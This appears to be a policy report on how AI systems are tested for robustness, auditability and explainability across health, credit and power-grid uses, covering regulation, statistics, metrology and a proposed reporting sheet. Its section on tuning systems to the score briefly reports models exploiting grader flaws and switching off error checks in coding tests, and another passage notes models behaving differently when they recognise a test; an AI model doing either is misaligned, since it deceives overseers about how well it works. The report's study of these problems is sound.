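| Case | Property measured | Data or simulator | Threshold | Who runs the test | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC standards | Robustness, with guidance on explainability | None | Developers set their own | Developers or laboratories | Voluntary | Statistical methods still in draft |
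| EU AI Act | Accuracy, robustness, logging, transparency | None | An "appropriate" level | Providers, or outside bodies for most medical devices | Binding | High-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 |
| Health (ITU and WHO) | Mainly diagnostic accuracy | Secret patient data, as planned | None | A trusted third party, as planned | None | Ended with a prototype |
| Credit | Quality of explanations | Loan records | None agreed | Lenders and researchers | Lenders must give reasons but need not test them | No official benchmark |
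| Power grids | Robustness to lost lines and false data | Free simulator | None for software | Competition organisers and researchers | None for software | In use for research |
| Certification | How a company manages its AI | Company records and interviews | Pass or fail | Certifiers | Voluntary | In use |
| Joint tests by AI institutes | Safety and skill of language models | Shared prompts and simulated tools | None | Government institutes | None | Guidance published, agents next |
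| United Nations | None | A database of documents | None | Nobody | None | More than 870 entries |

No case combines a shared test, a pass mark and legal force. The EU AI Act has legal force but specifies no test data or figures. Anyone can use the grid simulator, but no regulator requires it. Certification is the only case in which outsiders routinely check companies against fixed requirements, but they do not check how well the companies' products work. In January 2026 the British accreditation body UKAS accredited the certifier BSI to certify AI, which BMTA, a trade association for testing firms, describes as the world's first such accreditation.

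### The same five-point drop in three sectors

Even identical scores can have very different consequences. Suppose a hospital, a lender and a grid operator each test an AI alarm on 10,000 cases. Each alarm normally detects 90% of the events it looks for, but only 85% under stress, such as new monitors at the hospital, a recession for the lender or faulty sensors on the grid.

| | Sepsis patients | Loan defaults | Dangerous grid states |
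|---|---|---|---|
| Events in 10,000 cases | 700 | 400 | 10 |
| Missed at 90% | 70 | 40 | 1 |
| Missed at 85% | 105 | 60 | 1.5 |
| Extra misses under stress | 35 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Standard error of the 90% score | 1.1 points | 1.5 points | 9.5 points |

A benchmark that reported only the drop would rate all three alarms the same. The lender can cover 20 more bad loans by charging slightly more interest, but some of the 35 additional sepsis patients missed could die. The grid operator would miss only one more dangerous state in every two tests of this size, but a single miss could black out a region.

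The grid operator also has the least reliable score. The standard error, which shows how far chance typically moves a score, is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the detection rate and *n* is the number of events. The 9,990 safe grid states don't count towards *n*, because they provide no information about how many dangerous ones the alarm detects. With 10 events the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 10), or about 9.5 percentage points, nearly twice the drop that the operator wants to measure.

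Ten dangerous states are too few to distinguish a detection rate of 90% from one of 85%. The score moves in steps of 10 percentage points, so a result of 85% is not possible. If two alarms with these true detection rates were each tested on ten dangerous states, the worse alarm would do at least as well as the better one about half the time.

The operator would need about 680 dangerous states under normal conditions and another 680 under stress to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. At the natural rate, collecting each set would take about 680,000 cases. A simulator can produce dangerous states on purpose, but a hospital cannot do the same with sepsis.

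But a test full of dangerous states would make the grid alarm look more useful than it is. If each of the three alarms also goes off in 5% of safe cases, about 58% of sepsis alerts and 43% of loan alerts are correct under normal conditions. The grid alarm gives about 500 false alerts for every 9 correct ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are correct. A dispatcher would soon stop paying attention to it, although it has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the sepsis alarm.

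### Differences that no formula removes

With enough events, statisticians can accurately measure how much each disturbance lowers performance, but they cannot work out how much image noise is equivalent to a recession or power cut. Each sector has to decide which disturbances matter. Tamponi and colleagues note that resistance to deliberate attacks is crucial for self-driving cars but not necessarily relevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. Researchers already use separate benchmarks for different disturbances, such as RobustBench for deliberate attacks and WILDS for distribution shift.

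The consequences of errors differ too. A video filter for children should block some harmless films to avoid showing a harmful one. A shop that wants to catch most thieves may accept more false alerts from its theft detection system. If both systems lost five points of accuracy, a buyer would need to know which errors had become more common.

Explanations are even harder to compare because their quality depends on who reads them. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) points out that one clinician may find an explanation sound and another may find it unacceptable. Judgements are likely to differ more between a loan applicant, who can take a week to read a letter, and a dispatcher, who may have to act within minutes.

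Access to data also affects what a score represents. Grid developers can all test on the same simulated cases, but when hospitals test on their own patients' data, a difference between two hospitals' scores may come partly from differences between their patients.

Finally, suppliers update some systems far more often than others. A year-old score could still be accurate for a system that reads X-rays but out of date for a chatbot that has been updated since.

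### What measurement science requires

Metrology, the science of measurement, has strict rules about which numbers people can compare. Its standard vocabulary (JCGM, 2012), from a joint committee of international organisations that includes ISO and IEC, defines a quantity as a property whose size can be expressed "as a number and a reference". The reference can be a unit, a measurement procedure or a reference material.

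Two quantities can share a unit without being comparable. Torque, the turning force on a bolt, and energy have the same physical dimensions, but by convention they are different kinds of quantity, so people don't compare their sizes. Similarly, drops in sepsis detection and grid detection are not comparable, even though both are measured in percentage points.

The quantity being measured also needs a precise definition. JCGM uses the term "definitional uncertainty" for the part of the uncertainty that comes from missing detail in the definition. More data cannot reduce this part. If two hospitals disagree about what counts as sepsis, testing another 100,000 patients will not settle which score is right. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), says that many AI evaluations do not precisely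 state what they measured. It lists how far test results carry over between domains as an open question.

Medical laboratories often deal with a hard-to-define quantity by agreeing on a reference material. For example, they can measure the hormone lutropin in blood against a standard sample from WHO and report the result in international units. AI laboratories could do something similar by first testing a reference model that never changes. If a laboratory measured 88% for a reference model with an agreed score of 91%, it would know that something in its set-up was lowering the results.

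Results also have to hold up when someone else repeats the test. Metrologists use "repeatability" for agreement between repeated tests in the same laboratory with the same equipment, and "reproducibility" for agreement between different laboratories. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of measures for checking medical AI data, includes a formula from the ISO 5725 series that combines the two:

*s*<sub>R</sub>² = variance of the laboratories' averages + (1 − 1/*n*) × *s*<sub>r</sub>²

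Here *s*<sub>R</sub> is the typical variation between results from different laboratories, *s*<sub>r</sub> is the variation within one laboratory, and *n* is the number of runs per laboratory.

Suppose three laboratories each run the same test of a sepsis alarm four times, and their average detection rates are 88%, 90% and 95%. The variance of those averages is 13. If runs within a laboratory typically vary by 2 points, the variance within a laboratory, *s*<sub>r</sub>², is 4, and the variance of single results across laboratories, *s*<sub>R</sub>², is 13 + ¾ × 4 = 16. Results from different laboratories therefore typically vary by 4 points, twice as much as repeat runs in one laboratory. Two single results from different laboratories could be 10 points apart. If one laboratory tested the alarm under normal conditions and another tested it under stress, a five-point drop would not show that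 stress had made the alarm worse.

AI testers rarely have the data for this calculation. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of the comparisons. 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. These figures come from public reports, so they may not apply to the X-ray or grid software that companies test privately.

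Measuring something can also change it. JCGM gives the example of a voltmeter that lowers the voltage of the battery it is connected to. An engineer can correct for this using the internal resistances of the battery and the meter. A language model may behave differently because it recognises a test, but nobody has an equally reliable formula for correcting its score.

Robustness comes closest of the three properties to meeting these requirements. Testers can define a detection rate for one use, fix the stress and calculate the uncertainty, although they often do not report it. The main things missing are a common reference and repeated tests in several laboratories. Testers can break auditability down into things they can count, such as missing log entries, but it is unclear how often two auditors would agree. Explainability has no agreed quantity to measure yet. Adel and colleagues at Britain's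 National Physical Laboratory (NPL) report that many aspects of performance have universally agreed metrics, but that ways to assess newer properties such as explainability are not yet widely accepted.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly says that AI risk assessment generally lacks standardisation, repeatability and precision. It adds that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. In the grid example, an operator who cannot tell 90% from 85% has to plan for an alarm that may be much worse than either.

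### Can general standards fix the methods and leave thresholds to each sector?

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes a division similar to the one Tamponi and colleagues suggest for robustness. General standards would set out test methods and the form of the evidence, and sector profiles would add operating conditions, metrics and pass marks. For example, a general standard could describe how to test a system on unfamiliar data, and a clinical profile could require a minimum detection rate for patient groups with different rates of the disease. A railway profile could use the same tests with different pass marks, so laboratories could reuse their tools and expertise.

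One argument is that AI is usually a component of a larger system, so its score alone cannot determine the risk. For example, the risk from a program that predicts equipment failures depends on whether engineers believe its warnings and how they change their maintenance plans.

The proposal works well for much of the alarm example. One general standard could require all three organisations to report their detection and false-alarm rates with and without stress, the number of events and the uncertainty. It could also require each laboratory to report how much its results vary between runs and types of hardware. Bisconti and Galisai want the measured properties to stay within stated limits, but they do not expect an AI system to give identical outputs every time.

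General standards could go further and require every test to be large enough to detect the drop that the sector considers unacceptable. The grid operator's ten events would be too few, whatever the pass mark. JCGM calls the underlying idea "target uncertainty", the most uncertainty that users can accept for a given purpose.

The division between methods and thresholds is less clear in practice, because a sector also has to define the event, choose the disturbances and decide how to count. For a sepsis alarm, it has to choose whether to count patients or individual predictions. Bisconti and Galisai allow for some of this by including metrics and operating conditions in the profiles, but the results have less in common as each profile adds more.

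A whole sector may also be too broad for one pass mark. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) discusses software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The software should perform better than dermatologists if it replaces their yearly check-ups, but a lower standard may be enough if it only gives family doctors a second opinion. Even when software is compared with dermatologists, someone has to choose between the average dermatologist and the best one. Pass marks therefore have to depend on the use, and health alone would need many.

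Somebody also has to write and enforce the profiles. Bisconti and Galisai warn that sector and digital authorities may each assume the other is responsible for a particular check.

A NIST draft from August 2026 leaves even more to individual organisations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft's four-stage method for building customised assessments instead of using "one-size-fits-all tests". This should help a hospital find out whether a product suits its wards, but it would not help buyers compare results from different hospitals. Sector profiles are a better compromise for products that many organisations use in the same way.

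### The case for a single grade

A small clinic that wants to buy an X-ray reader may not have anyone who can interpret a certified radius or a confidence interval. A letter grade would be easier to understand. Publishing the grades would also give suppliers a reason to compete on safety.

Supporters of a single grade also have a good answer to the charge that it hides value judgements. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide which metrics matter most when each is reported separately. That decision falls to whoever sets the separate pass marks. A panel of doctors, engineers and patients might decide better than a hospital manager who has only an hour to consider twelve figures.

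The result can depend more on the weights given to robustness, auditability and explainability than on the products. Suppose one product scores 90 for robustness and 60 for both auditability and explainability, while another scores 70, 75 and 75. With equal weights, the second scores higher overall, by 73 to 70. If robustness counts for half, the first scores higher, by 75 to 72.5. A hospital and a grid operator could have good reasons for choosing different weights, so a single grade for both sectors would be wrong for at least one of them.

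Letter grades also cannot be averaged, so an A for robustness and a C for auditability do not make a B. The grades are what JCGM calls ordinal quantities, like a patient's description of pain on a scale from zero to five. They can be ranked, but the distance between them has no meaning.

A grade can also fail to show how little the testers examined. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) therefore keeps coverage, the share of planned criteria that testers checked, separate from the results. A credit model that passed every test in a growing economy but that nobody tested for a recession should not get the same grade as one that passed in both.

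A single grade can work for fridges because they all do the same job and laboratories can measure their electricity use in a standard way. The EU energy label shows a letter grade and the electricity use in kilowatt-hours, so buyers can check the figure behind the grade. By 2021 so many appliances had reached the top classes that the EU reset the scale.

An AI grade could follow this example if it covered only one use, such as detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays. A product would have to meet a minimum for each property, and the detailed results would appear below the grade. Reuel and colleagues have built a tool that presents the same records in separate views for researchers and policymakers. It also traces each score to its source. For example, a headline score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on the MATH benchmark is its accuracy on one part of a version called MATH-500.

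### How suppliers can tune a system to the score

Any published score gives suppliers an incentive to improve the score instead of the product. If a hospital benchmark reported only detection rates, the maker of the sepsis alarm could set it to go off at a lower level of risk. That might restore the detection rate under stress from 85% to 90%, but raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%. The alarm would find 35 more patients with sepsis but give 465 more false alarms, or about 13 for each extra patient.

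A hospital might accept a change that detects more cases but also raises more false alarms. On a power grid, the same change would add about 1,000 false alarms for each additional dangerous state it detected. A benchmark should therefore publish detection and false-alarm rates together, so that a supplier cannot improve one without revealing the effect on the other.

Some systems find shortcuts themselves. CAISI distinguishes "solution contamination", in which a model gets access to the answers, from "grader gaming", in which it exploits a flaw in the scoring. In coding tests, for example, models have switched off the checks meant to detect errors in their programs.

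Secret test data can prevent some of this. In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme in which organisations contribute private data and a task, and developers submit models for testing. NIST plans to publish each model's scores with the data set, task, metric and uncertainty. The programme began with only three tests and results from one model, but NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks, data sets and domains. Participation is voluntary, and developers can still tune their models to a metric they know. Changing the disturbances between rounds would make such tuning harder, but organisers would then need a reference model to check whether the new round was more difficult.

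Testers can distort a benchmark too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automatic grading can lead testers to favour qualities that a machine can easily score. They might measure explainability by counting the words in an explanation because this is cheaper than asking nurses to use it.

### A common reporting sheet

A reporting sheet could make test results easier to read without combining them into a single score. The sheet below is for the sepsis alarm in the earlier example, and any entries that example did not cover are invented.

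| Entry | What every sector reports alike | What each sector sets | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Version, settings and test date | Which changes require a new test | Version 2.3, March 2027 |
| Use | Purpose and user | Permitted uses | Warns ward nurses, who call a doctor |
| Events | Number of events and cases | Definition of an event and unit of counting | 700 patients with sepsis among 10,000 |
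| Stress | Type, strength and source | Which disturbances to test | New monitors with noisier readings |
| Detection | Rate with and without stress, with 95% intervals | How early a warning must come | 90% (88–92%), then 85% (82–87%) |
| False alarms | Rate with and without stress | How many staff can handle | 5% in both conditions |
| Coverage | Share of planned conditions tested | List of conditions | 8 of 10, no children or pregnant women |
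| Records | Share of sampled decisions reconstructed, and longest time | Which records to keep, and for how long | 20 of 20, longest three hours |
| Explanation | Number of users, their task and their results | Who the users are and what they must be able to do | 24 nurses spotted 60 of 96 wrong alerts |
| Tester | Name, source of payment and any repeat by another laboratory | Required qualifications | University laboratory, paid by the hospital, no repeat |
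| Pass mark | Figure, who set it and why | The figure itself | At least 85% under stress, set by the hospital |

The alarm in the last entry scores exactly 85% under stress, but its true rate could be as low as 82%. The hospital has to decide in advance whether the score or the lower end of the interval must reach the pass mark. If it chooses the lower end, the alarm does not pass.

A regulator comparing this sheet with one for a grid alarm could see that the hospital had better evidence, because its test covered 700 events and the grid test covered 10, but could not conclude that the sepsis alarm was more robust. Sheets from two hospitals that used the same definition of sepsis and applied the same stress would be much easier to compare, especially if both hospitals had also tested the same reference model.

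Reuel and colleagues do not want to require testers to fill in every field of their reporting format, because long forms duplicate work and few people use them. But voluntary reporting has left large gaps. In their analysis, half of the benchmarks had documentation for at most 10.7% of the fields. Regulators should therefore require a short list of entries for systems that could seriously harm people, starting with the version, the number of events, the stress and the uncertainty.

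Some details should stay confidential. ISED suggests that testers share different amounts of information with the public, trusted bodies and developers. A grid operator could publish the alarm's detection rate, show regulators which false sensor readings made it fail, and give the supplier the full logs to help fix the fault.
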